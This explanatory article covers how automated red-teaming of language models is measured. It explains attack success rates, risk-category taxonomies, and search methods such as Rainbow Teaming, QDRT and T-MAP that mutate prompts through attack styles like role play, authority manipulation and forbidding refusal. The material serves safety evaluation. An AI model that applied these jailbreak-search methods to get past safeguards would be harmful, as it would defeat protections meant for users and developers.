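# Measuring how well automated red-teaming covers risk categories

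## What automated red-teaming measures and why results are split by risk category

In automated red-teaming, one AI model searches for prompts that make another produce harmful output. The model being tested, called the target model, is usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Its developer has trained it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon, and red-teaming tests whether it still refuses when someone tries to get around that training.

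The term "red-teaming" comes from American military war games of the Cold War, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Security professionals later adopted the colours, using red for people who try to break into a building or computer network and blue for people who defend it, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The term is used more loosely in AI, where a red-teamer may only type prompts into a chatbot and read the replies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, another US agency, is more specific about the flaws and lists harmful or discriminatory outputs first.

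### How a search works and what it counts

Writing attack prompts by hand is expensive, which limits how many there are and how much they vary. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, proposed giving the job to a language model. Their procedure has three steps, and later methods have mostly kept them:

1. A "red" model writes test prompts.
2. The target model answers each one.
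3. A judge scores the answers as harmful or harmless.

The judge in their experiments was a classifier, a model trained to sort text into classes. A judge can also be a general-purpose language model with written instructions, or a person.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a much smaller version of it judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers gave Gopher a one-line opening for a list of questions and let it run until it had written half a million distinct ones. The judge marked the replies to 18,444 of these, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The comparison set had 2,598 opening questions written by paid human adversaries. Some of the failures were also new, since 37 of the 100 phrases most typical of the offensive replies did not occur in the human set.

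Many later systems use a mutator, a model that rewrites existing prompts into new candidate attacks, instead of writing every prompt from scratch. They keep the candidates that work best.

The 3.7 per cent is an attack success rate (ASR), the standard figure in this field:

ASR = attacks that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attacks

Studies use different denominators for the success rate. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red-teaming with different personas, divides by the number of attempted attacks. It also reports a second rate, the share of search iterations that contained at least one success. Other studies divide by the number of attack goals. A goal is the underlying request, such as help setting up a phishing website. A single goal may get hundreds of tries, and it counts as a success if any of them works.

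Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much hangs on this choice. When one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each sampled response has an independent 1 per cent chance of success (p), the chance that at least one of 392 responses (K) succeeds is 98 per cent. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89 per cent for one method and 31 per cent for another. The first method was allowed 392 sampled responses per goal, and the second was allowed one.

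An ASR depends on the target model, the prompts, the number of tries and the judge. It does not measure the chance that an ordinary user will see something harmful. A single confirmed success is easier to interpret because it proves that the flaw exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming aims only for this kind of "existence proof". Finding no failures is weaker evidence. Perez and colleagues took it to show low risk only for prompts like those in the test, and warned that a biased red model or a faulty judge could miss whole kinds of failure.

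### Why early searches repeated themselves

Perez and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the red model for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. The most aggressive setting pushed the success rate above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to draw an offensive reply, so the red model learned to ask that repeatedly.

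The training objective leads to mode collapse, in which the attacking model keeps writing nearly the same prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines T(y, z) as the judge's harm score, between 0 and 1, for a reply z to a prompt y, and R(y) as the average score over the target's possible replies to y. Training maximises the average of R(y) over the prompts the attacking model writes. This objective does not reward variety, so an attacker that writes its single best prompt every time scores at least as well as one that alternates it with a slightly weaker one. Perez and colleagues had earlier added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacking model's starting behaviour, which helped but led to fewer successful attacks.

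The problem has persisted since the models of 2022. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker and a small target model against each other and measured how much the attacks on each request differed in meaning. The three training runs ended with similar shares of the original spread (63, 61 and 63 per cent), while first-try success against the untrained target rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In two of the runs the spread grew before it shrank, and the test used only 26 harmful requests.

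Tava measured repetition within a request. For someone who wants to know where a model is weak, it is worse if the attacks keep falling into the same kind of harm. *Active Attacks* (2025), a paper on training attackers to keep finding new kinds of attacks, sorted prompts with Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier that covers eleven hazards. Example prompts from earlier reward-driven methods fell into a single hazard, while the paper reports that its own method reached six. A high ASR from one of the earlier methods would have accurately shown a weakness in one hazard but revealed little about the other ten.

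### Sorting prompts by harm

Researchers responded by tracking which risk categories their successful attacks fell into. A risk category is a named type of harm, such as self-harm or fraud, and a risk taxonomy is a list of these categories with rules for what belongs in each. Many studies also record the attack style, which is the method a prompt uses to get an answer, such as role play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an AI benchmarking consortium, treats the two as independent, so any attack style can be combined with any risk category.

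A prompt's behavioural descriptor is the set of labels that classify it, such as "fraud, role play". Some searches store their prompts in an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination of labels. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, made this design popular by searching for a good attack in every cell.

Coverage is the share of cells or categories that a search has reached. A cell may count as reached as soon as it holds a prompt, or only once an attack in it has succeeded. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, counts a unit of its taxonomy only after at least one success. Its taxonomy sorts techniques instead of harms, so an attacker that breaks many scenarios with one technique has a high attack success rate (ASR) and low coverage. The same can happen with harm categories when most successful attacks fall into only a few of them.

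### Two models with the same total

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 prompts, ten in each of ten risk categories, to two models. Each model gives a harmful answer to 20 of them. Model A fails twice in every category. Model B fails on all ten prompts about fraud and all ten about self-harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Overall ASR (share of prompts) | 20% | 20% |
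| Average of the ten category rates | 20% | 20% |
| Highest category rate | 20% | 100% |
| Lowest category rate | 20% | 0% |
| Coverage (categories with at least one success) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The two models look alike in the total and in the average over categories, but their per-category profiles, the lists of ASRs by risk category, are very different. Model B's developer can see from its profile where to start work. Model A's problems are smaller and spread over ten categories, though they may all reflect one general problem.

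Model B's overall ASR also depends largely on the mix of prompts in the test set. If fraud and self-harm made up half of the prompts instead of a fifth, its overall ASR would be 50 per cent, and if the tester left them out, it would be zero. Model A would score 20 per cent in either case.

Real models do differ in this way. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, with 15,652 attempts against each. The overall ASR per attempt was 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 for Fable 5 and 8.19 for Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity requests the figures were 9.24, 0.28 and 1.17 per cent, so the model in the middle overall was by far the weakest there. On child safety Fable 5.1, the worst of the three overall, was narrowly the best. (The attacking model was a newer one in the Fable 5.1 tests, which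 makes the exact gaps less certain.)

### Does the profile belong to the model?

Per-category success rates may not reflect how weak the model is in each category. If a search succeeds about equally often in every category, the model may be equally weak in all of them, or the search and the judge may have made the rates similar.

Either the search or the judge could make the rates similar across categories. A search that keeps trying in each category until something works will push all the rates towards 100 per cent, even if some categories were much harder to break. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in five would give a failure rate of about 20 per cent in every category for a model that never failed.

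But chance is unlikely to produce a profile as flat as Model A's. If 20 failures fell at random on the 100 prompts, the probability of exactly two in every category would be about 1 in 16,000. On average, about one category would have no failures and about one would have four or more. A perfectly even result from ten prompts per category would be a reason to check whether something in the procedure is evening out the categories.

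In the MLCommons benchmark, the share of unsafe responses varied less between risk categories under attack than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 24 requests in each of eleven risk categories, first as plain requests and then disguised using eleven known attacks. With plain requests, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56 per cent for violent crimes (three responses out of 192) to 20.31 per cent for sexual content. Under attack, it ranged from 14.78 to 22.66 per cent across the categories, rising to 16.67 per cent for violent crimes and falling to 17.67 per cent for sexual content.

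Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks disguise a request so that the model no longer recognises it, which reduces refusals most in the categories where the model used to refuse most. That is plausible, and it would mean that the evenness across categories comes from the models. But it could also come from false alarms by their judge, which flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe responses in its calibration sample as unsafe. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower over the full benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65 per cent of all responses under attack. False alarms were evidently rare on plain requests about violent crime, where it flagged three of 192 responses. Responses to disguised prompts are harder to judge, though, and false alarms there would raise the rates most in the categories with the lowest rates, because those have the most safe responses to misjudge. The published rates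 are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the unevenness in attack success rates across risk categories comes from small sample sizes. In a category of ten prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by ten points. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, had categories of only two to four cases, so one outcome moved the rate by 25 to 50 points.

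The weakest category can also depend on the attack. Franco tested Opus 4.8 with one-shot persuasion and with a tree search, which tries many variants of a prompt and builds on the promising ones. Both attacks used the same requests and final judges. Under the tree search, child safety was the weakest category, with 18.6 per cent of attempts succeeding. Under one-shot persuasion, that rate fell to 2.9 per cent, and cybersecurity was weakest at 7.0 per cent. A developer who saw only one set of results would misjudge which category was weakest under the other attack.

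High failure rates can also come from flawed prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten per category. Models had "failed" on 80 to 94 per cent of the prompts in certain categories, including adult content, without any attack. The adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

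## How a search defines its categories and places prompts in them

A success rate for fraud is misleading if some of the prompts counted under fraud are not about fraud. A person can check every prompt in a small fixed test set, as Chouldechova and colleagues did, but an automated search may write thousands of prompts, so a program has to label them. The program can assign the label before a model writes the prompt or infer it afterwards from the prompt and the reply. Researchers use both methods, which produce different kinds of errors.

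### The descriptor function and MAP-Elites

Many of these programs use quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions, each good of its kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem with two functions. X is the set of all possible solutions, which in red-teaming means all possible prompts.

- The fitness function f: X → R gives each solution a number for its quality. For an attack prompt, this could be the probability, according to a classifier, that the target model's reply is unsafe.
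- The descriptor function d: X → Z gives each solution a position in a feature space Z. For an attack prompt, the position could be "fraud, role play".

For each position z, the search looks for the solution x with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z. An attack about fraud is therefore compared only with other attacks about fraud.

Some descriptors are easy to compute. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for cybersecurity failures, one axis of their grid was prompt length, in ten bins from 100 to 1,000 characters. Risk categories are harder to assign because a person or a model has to read the text and judge which category it fits.

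Rainbow Teaming and several later systems build on MAP-Elites, a general search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The name is short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The method divides Z into cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each one, called the elite:

1. Create some random solutions and put each into the cell that d gives for it.
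2. Pick a stored solution x at random and change it a little to make a new solution x′.
3. Compute the fitness f(x′) and the descriptor z′ = d(x′).
4. If cell z′ is empty, store x′ there. If the cell already has an elite, replace it only if x′ has higher fitness, and otherwise discard x′.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the cell for fraud with role play holds a prompt of fitness 0.6, and the cell for self-harm with slang is empty. The program would discard a new prompt of fitness 0.5 if it landed in the fraud cell, but keep it if it landed in the self-harm cell. It would keep even a prompt of fitness 0.1 in the empty cell, so a filled cell does not necessarily contain a working attack.

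The search keeps weak prompts because it can build new attacks from them. Samvelyan and colleagues call stored prompts "stepping stones", because an attack that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for cybercrime. A search that kept only its best prompts overall would discard many of these starting points.

MAP-Elites derives the label from the finished solution. The random change in step 2 could put x′ anywhere in the grid, and its cell is unknown until the program computes d(x′).

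### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues used a 100-cell grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The risk categories, which extend the first Llama Guard classifier's list, are terrorism, cybercrime, fraud, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, sexual content, discrimination, and violence and hate.

The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects.

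A language model starts the archive by writing prompts for the risk categories from scratch and then rewriting them in the attack styles. Every iteration after that follows the same steps.

The program first draws a parent prompt at random from the archive. It separately draws a destination cell, favoring cells whose stored prompt works badly. In the paper's illustration, the parent is in "criminal planning, role play" and the destination is "fraud and scams, misspellings".

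The mutator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then rewrites the parent once for each axis of the grid. The first rewrite changes the subject to fraud and the second changes the style to misspellings.

The program next compares the new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share, and drops the new prompt if the score is too high. With the threshold at 0.6, this similarity filter removed about 24 per cent of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the search tended to reuse one effective prompt in many cells.

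If the new prompt passes, the target model answers it. The judge, also a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already stored in the destination cell and picks the more harmful one. It repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order, because language models can favour an answer for its position. The majority result decides which prompt stays in the cell, and the program discards the other. If the cell was empty, the program stores the new prompt without a comparison.

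MAP-Elites would compare two fitness scores at this point. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred a direct comparison because language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one, and because no later prompt can beat one that has already reached a score's fixed maximum.

One iteration usually takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, with each call handling a batch of prompts. A run of 2,000 iterations needs 14,000 calls. After such runs, GPT-4 judged about 92 per cent of the 100 archived prompts successful against two small Llama models, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

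### Labels chosen before the prompt exists

Rainbow Teaming puts each new prompt in the cell it instructed the mutator to write for, without computing d(x′). Samvelyan and colleagues had good reasons for this. A classifier that sorted the prompts could make mistakes, and a mutator without an assigned cell might neglect whole categories. Choosing the cell first also lets the program focus on cells that still lack a good attack.

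The drawback is that the label records an instruction, and the mutator may not have followed it. If the mutator was told to turn a prompt about burglary into one about fraud and the result is still about burglary, the archive will list a burglary prompt under fraud.

The judge does not correct such mistakes. Its task is to pick the more unethical, illegal or dangerous of two replies, and it sees neither the prompts nor the name of the cell. For example, the fraud cell might hold a prompt that drew a mildly harmful reply about fake invoices. If a new prompt meant for that cell has drifted towards violence and draws a much worse reply, it wins and replaces the old one. The comparison could therefore even encourage drift towards whatever kind of harm the judge treats as most serious.

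Samvelyan and colleagues measured success in two ways, which gives some evidence of how often prompts drifted into the wrong risk category. GPT-4 marked each reply as safe or unsafe, whatever its category. Llama Guard counted a reply as a success only if it violated the risk category of its cell. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the ASR (here the share of archived prompts that succeeded) was 92 per cent by GPT-4 and 95 per cent by Llama Guard. The Llama Guard figure should have been much lower if many prompts had drifted, so gross mislabelling was probably rare in the finished archives.

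I would not put it more strongly than "probably", for two reasons.

On a sample of 100 prompts and replies, Llama Guard marked 77 as unsafe, while GPT-4 marked 66 and four human annotators marked an average of 70. The categories overlap. A reply that helps someone plan a credit-card scam fits both fraud and criminal planning, so it would pass Llama Guard's check in either row. Neither measure tested whether a prompt was written in the attack style of its column.

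Overlap between categories also affects how to read a full grid. A model that is too willing to help plan crimes could fail in the criminal planning, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism rows, all for the same reason.

A broad category also lets the search settle on whichever request in it is easiest to get through. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of their method on JailbreakBench, a public test set of specific harmful behaviours. They kept the ten attack styles but replaced the ten risk categories with 100 of these behaviours, which gave 1,000 prompts. Each prompt got four replies and counted as a success if any was harmful. According to Llama Guard, 66 prompts succeeded, covering 41 behaviours, but only eight did according to JailbreakBench's own classifier, covering seven behaviours.

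With Llama Guard and four replies per prompt, between 90 and 96 per cent of the prompts on the broad grid succeeded against the model they were written for, compared with 6.6 per cent on the specific behaviours. A success in the fraud row means that the model gave some harmful answer about fraud, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would help with a particular fraud.

### Labels measured afterwards

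*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) returned to measuring the label. Its method, QDRT, uses the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming. The eleventh, "straightforward request", is for prompts that use no trick. Rainbow Teaming's grid has no such style, so a plain request in its archive always appears under some trick.

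Given a prompt and a reply, Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a code for the category that the reply may violate. Like any language model, it produces its output by assigning probabilities to tokens, the words or pieces of words that could come next. Wang and colleagues use these probabilities directly. For a prompt x and a reply y, they take three numbers:

- r(x, y), the unsafe score, is the probability that Llama Guard 3 gives to the token "unsafe".
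- p(c | x, y) is the probability that it gives to the token for risk category c.
- p(s | x) is the probability that a second language model, which sees only the prompt, gives to attack style s.

QDRT trains models to write attacks, where Rainbow Teaming improves a stored set of prompts. In a training step, the program picks a cell (c, s) and instructs an attacking model to write a prompt for it. The reward for the prompt is

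reward(c, s, x) = E[ p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y) ]

where E is the average over the replies the target might give. In practice the program estimates it from sampled replies.

Say the requested cell is fraud with role play. (Llama Guard 3 in fact lists fraud under non-violent crimes, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the category probability is 0.5, the style probability 0.4 and the unsafe score 0.9, this reply contributes

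0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18

If the reply were just as unsafe but mostly about violence, the probability for fraud might be 0.05, and the result would drop to 0.018. Rainbow Teaming's judge does not penalize leaving the category in this way. The target might also refuse the same prompt on a second try. If the unsafe score were then 0.05 and the other two numbers matched those of the original reply, the second reply would contribute 0.01, and the average of the original and second replies would be 0.095.

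Because the reward multiplies the probabilities, it favours attacks that are typical of one category over attacks that fall between two. If Llama Guard 3 splits its probability evenly between privacy and non-violent crimes for a reply about stolen personal data, the prompt can score at most 0.5 in either cell, however harmful the reply is.

The program stores each prompt under the category and style that the classifiers rate most probable, even if it had requested a different cell, so a prompt requested for fraud can be stored under violent crimes. This is the third step of MAP-Elites, with classifiers in place of d. Each cell can hold many prompts. Once a cell is full, a new prompt is added only if its unsafe score is higher than that of the lowest-scoring prompt there. About half of the training steps reuse stored prompts.

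Wang and colleagues train four attacking models, based on the small language model GPT-2, and assign each some of the attack styles. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles according to which ones each model produces most. The researchers divide the work by style because a style usually carries over from one risk category to another quite easily.

They compared QDRT with two other ways of training an attacker. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method, used here to maximise the unsafe score. GFlowNets train a model to write prompts in proportion to their reward, which preserves more variety than always going for the highest one. QDRT itself uses GFlowNet training, with the reward and storage described above. Coverage here is the share of the 154 cells that hold at least one prompt, whether or not the attack succeeded:

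| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| GFlowNets | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| QDRT | 97% | 99% | 97% |

Naming the cell in the instruction increased coverage even before any reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker fine-tuned on example prompts alone covered 60 per cent of the cells, compared with 75 per cent when the examples came with instructions that named the risk category and attack style.

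But the comparison in the table favours QDRT, because Llama Guard 3 is used both to train and to grade the attackers. All three methods learned from its unsafe score, but only QDRT also learned from its category probabilities, which determine which cells count as covered. GPT-4.1 has the same double role for attack styles in this experiment. If Llama Guard 3 tended to label any text that mentions voting as an elections risk, QDRT's attackers could learn to mention voting and fill the elections row without finding a real weakness there. It is hard to say how much of the 97 per cent comes from such quirks. Having people or an unrelated classifier relabel a sample of the prompts would give some idea.

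Measured labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues define role play as asking the model to take on a persona, but their example from the benchmark data is a request to write a misleading speech for a politician. The style classifier has to choose one of the 11 labels, even for a prompt that fits none of them well. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on a closed commercial model to assign styles as a limitation, because it makes wrong labels hard to diagnose.

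### Labels for the prompt and labels for the reply

Rainbow Teaming and QDRT differ partly in what their labels describe. Rainbow Teaming's labels describe what the prompt was supposed to ask for. In QDRT, the attack style describes the prompt, while the risk category depends on both the prompt and the reply. Llama Guard 3's category definitions describe replies, such as those that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes.

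This changes the success rates. For example, if 100 prompts ask for help with fraud, the target might refuse 80, help with fraud in 15 cases, and give harmful advice about hacking in the other five.

- If the label describes the prompt and any harmful reply counts, the ASR for fraud is 20 per cent of prompts.
- If the reply must also violate the prompt's own category, as in Samvelyan and colleagues' Llama Guard measure, the ASR is 15 per cent.
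- If the label describes the reply, fraud has 15 successes and hacking has five, but it is unclear what to divide them by, because the 80 refusals contain no harm to classify.

Calculating a category's success rate requires counting failed prompts as well as successful ones, so the category label must also apply to refused prompts. Labels based on the reply are better suited to counting which kinds of harm a search has produced. QDRT still labels refused prompts, because it always assigns the most probable category, but for a refusal that category can only reflect the prompt's topic.

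Labels based on the reply also depend on the target model. The same prompt might draw advice about fraud from one model and about hacking from another, which would put it in different rows of their archives. To compare two models on the same prompts, it is safer to label the prompts once and use those labels for both.

### Grids for agents and for other kinds of failure

The same design works for AI agents, which are models that can take actions with tools such as email or a web browser. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a grid of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. The risk categories describe what the agent's actions lead to: leaked data, loss of property, physical harm, broken laws or ethical rules, disrupted systems, harmful code, the production of unsafe information, and the spread of unsafe information. The attack styles include role play, posing as an authority, and forbidding the model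 to refuse.

As in Rainbow Teaming, the program picks the destination cell before the mutator writes the prompt. The judge then assigns one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it carried out part of the harmful action, or it completed the action. Unlike the judge in Rainbow Teaming, this judge receives the name of the cell's risk category. But the levels measure how fully the agent carried out the requested action, so a completed action from the wrong risk category could still get the top level.

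T-MAP writes a starting prompt for all 64 cells before the search begins, so coverage is better measured by how many cells contain a completed attack than by how many are filled. Averaged over five tool environments, 57.8 per cent of cells, or about 37, contained a completed attack. A simpler search modelled on Rainbow Teaming reached 32.5 per cent.

*T-MAP* also warns that even this kind of coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, because an attacker could apply different styles to the same sequence of tool calls. The roughly 37 completed attacks used only about 22 different sequences, so some cells held the same attack in different words.

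*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider idea of risk. Its grid crosses 12 risk categories with nine capabilities, such as reasoning, factual accuracy and the proper use of tools. Each test prompt gets one main risk category and one main capability, with optional extra tags if it touches on several. The tags are a sensible way to handle overlap, since a prompt can count once in the grid and still be linked to other categories.

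CART's 12 categories include several that are not types of harm in the way that fraud and self-harm are, such as hallucination (making unsupported claims with confidence), poor communication of uncertainty, and over-refusal (blocking legitimate requests). Over-refusal is the opposite failure to "jailbreak susceptibility", another of the categories, so training a model to refuse more might improve its jailbreak result but worsen its over-refusal result. Because "jailbreak susceptibility" is a single category, it combines weaknesses that Rainbow Teaming would have divided among ten types of harm.

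| Grid | Rows | Columns | Cells | When the risk label is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 10 risk categories | 10 attack styles | 100 | Before the prompt is written |
| QDRT | 14 risk categories | 11 attack styles | 154 | After the target replies |
| *T-MAP* | 8 risk categories | 8 attack styles | 64 | Before the prompt is written |
| CART | 12 risk categories | 9 capabilities | 108 | Before the prompt is written |

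The grids differ so much that their coverage figures are not comparable. Coverage of 50% means 32 cells about agents' actions in T-MAP's grid and 77 cells about text in QDRT's.

Some grids have no axis for harm. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks by strategy and by encoding method (how the attack disguises its text). It found that GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical and multi-turn framing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to direct requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Attacks on both models reached a fitness of 0.8, while none on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got above 0.4. Developers can use these results to choose which strategies and encodings to train against. But a search could fill every cell of such a grid with prompts about a single type of harm.

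*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves harm categories out of its archive. It tests agents by changing the environment around a harmless task, and groups the attacks by features such as which part of the environment changed or how the plan of attack is structured. The program can take these features from its own record of the attack, so they should be more reliable than harm labels, such as fraud, that a classifier assigns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, attacks that changed only the agent's workspace succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 71.2 per cent for the other seven parts of the environment. An attack counted as successful only if both a rule-based evaluator and a model judge confirmed it. These results suggest which part of the agent most needs protection, but not which harms are most likely.

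### Categories fixed in advance

Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed list of categories as a limitation of Rainbow Teaming and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically. The current method is not designed to find types of harm missing from its list. Its ten risk categories do not include privacy, defamation or false information about elections, all of which are on QDRT's list. A developer therefore cannot learn from a Rainbow Teaming archive how the target handles private data, however many successful attacks it contains.

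Even though QDRT labels prompts after generating them, it assigns each one to the most probable of its 14 categories. A new type of harm would therefore be placed in whichever existing category looked closest, and the coverage figure would not show that it was new.

CART lets testers change its list of categories for each deployment, but only before a run. During the run, the program can only choose among those categories. It requires each new prompt to differ from earlier ones in features such as language, profession or format, and it records what changed. Testers could search those records for groups of failures that deserve their own category.

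Chen and colleagues did something similar with OpenART. Their search can develop new plans of attack as it runs, although the rule for what counts as unsafe stays fixed in each scenario. They then reviewed records of the agents' actions and identified five recurring ways the attacks worked. In one, an agent checks content for safety but does not check again when equivalent content reappears in a place it trusts. In another, a tool keeps its name and interface but its function or destination changes, so a plan that was safe now does harm. These categories came from the results of the search, but they describe how the agents failed, not the type of harm that followed.

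## Llama Guard's list of risks and the lists that followed

Most searches cannot add a category once they have started, so the initial list determines which weaknesses they can report. Several of the studies described so far took their categories from Llama Guard, a series of safety classifiers that Meta began publishing in December 2023. Both the categories and their rules have changed since then, and "the Llama Guard categories" can now mean any of four lists.

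### The first six categories

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a classifier that a company could run on users' messages, on a chatbot's replies, or on both. To train it they needed a list of risks and a rule for where the line falls in each. They chose six categories:

| Category | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| Violence and Hate | Encouraging violence or helping someone plan it; slurs, hateful statements and advocating discrimination over characteristics such as race, religion or disability |
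| Sexual Content | Encouraging someone to engage in specific sex acts; erotic text |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | Encouraging or helping with crimes that involve getting, making or using illegal weapons, including explosives and chemical or biological agents |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Encouraging or helping with the illegal production, transfer or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or cannabis |
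| Suicide and Self-Harm | Encouraging self-harm or giving information on methods; answering a person who expresses an intent to self-harm with anything other than links to health resources |
| Criminal Planning | Encouraging or helping with other crimes, such as arson, kidnapping or theft, if no other category fits |

If someone tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, even a supportive reply breaks the self-harm rule unless it points to health resources. A tester who applied this rule would count some replies as harmful even though many people would call them inadequate at worst.

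Criminal Planning is a leftover category. Inan and colleagues reserve it for text that could not be read as violating any of the other five, so help with a violent crime belongs under Violence and Hate. This rule is hard to apply even to kidnapping, which they list under Criminal Planning, because it is difficult to see how anyone could help plan a kidnapping without helping to plan violence. Meta's red team labelled nearly 14,000 prompts for the project and put more than half of the harmful ones in Criminal Planning. A developer therefore learns very little from a high attack success rate (ASR) in this category about which crimes the model helps with.

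Inan and colleagues call their list a "sample taxonomy" and say they did not intend it to measure how well a model handles all risks. No standard list existed at the time. They picked risks that developers commonly consider, and they wanted to show that a language model could become a classifier that adapts to different rules. Llama Guard receives the categories in its instructions with each conversation, so a company can substitute its own without retraining the classifier. Success in all six categories shows that a search covered this sample, which is a much weaker result than covering the harms a model could cause.

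### What Rainbow Teaming added

Samvelyan and colleagues kept Llama Guard's six categories for Rainbow Teaming and added discrimination, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. Giving each addition its own row in the archive lets a developer see, for example, whether the model helps with fraud, although Llama Guard's rules already covered all four.

Violence and Hate already included advocating discrimination. Fraud and cybercrime had no category of their own, so they belonged under Criminal Planning. Terrorism fitted Violence and Hate, and often Guns and Illegal Weapons, which included explosives and biological agents.

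Adding fraud and cybercrime probably did not narrow Criminal Planning when Llama Guard checked the attacks, even though that category was meant only for crimes that fit nowhere else. Samvelyan and colleagues used the default definitions for the six old categories, wrote similar ones for the four new ones, and had Llama Guard judge each reply against the category of its own cell. In this mode, as Inan and colleagues describe it, the classifier's instructions contain only that one category. Without the others to rule out, it cannot properly limit Criminal Planning to crimes that fit nowhere else. A reply that helps with hacking could count as a success in the cybercrime row, and also in the criminal planning row if the same prompt were placed there.

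How much this matters depends on how testers count. Suppose a search produces 20 successful prompts, of which 12 get the target model to argue for discrimination and 8 get it to help with illegal drugs.

- If a reply counts in every category it violates, there are 12 successes under Violence and Hate, 12 under discrimination and eight under controlled substances. That makes 32 successes from 20 prompts, in three of the ten categories.
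- If each reply counts only in the category that fits it best, there are 20 successes in two of the ten categories.

Llama Guard's normal output allows the first way of counting, because it lists every category that a text violates. Rainbow Teaming gives each prompt a single cell, but its archive can still hold two nearly identical requests, one in the discrimination row and one in the Violence and Hate row, because its similarity filter compares a new prompt only with the prompt it came from. Both rows would then count as covered.

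Overlap also affects per-category profiles. Categories that share many requests tend to have similar success rates, so a list with four overlapping crime categories will give a more even-looking profile than a list with one.

### From six categories to fourteen

Meta reorganised the list in its second version and removed the leftover category. The *Llama Guard 2* page has eleven categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm and sexual content.

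Around the same time MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium behind the jailbreak test discussed earlier, was working on a list for the whole industry. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presented an early form. Llama Guard 3 follows the MLCommons categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for that version. The page lists the eleven categories of Llama Guard 2, with almost identical definitions, and adds defamation and elections. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page, which describes the smallest model in the family, also cites an MLCommons taxonomy of 13 hazards. The 8-billion-parameter model has a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, for attempts to misuse a tool that lets a chatbot run programs.

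The newest version is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from April 2025 that can also check images. Meta's page for it lists the same 14 categories, which NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* page describes as the MLCommons taxonomy plus code interpreter abuse. In August 2026, the menu on the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page of Meta's developer site did not list a Llama Guard 5.

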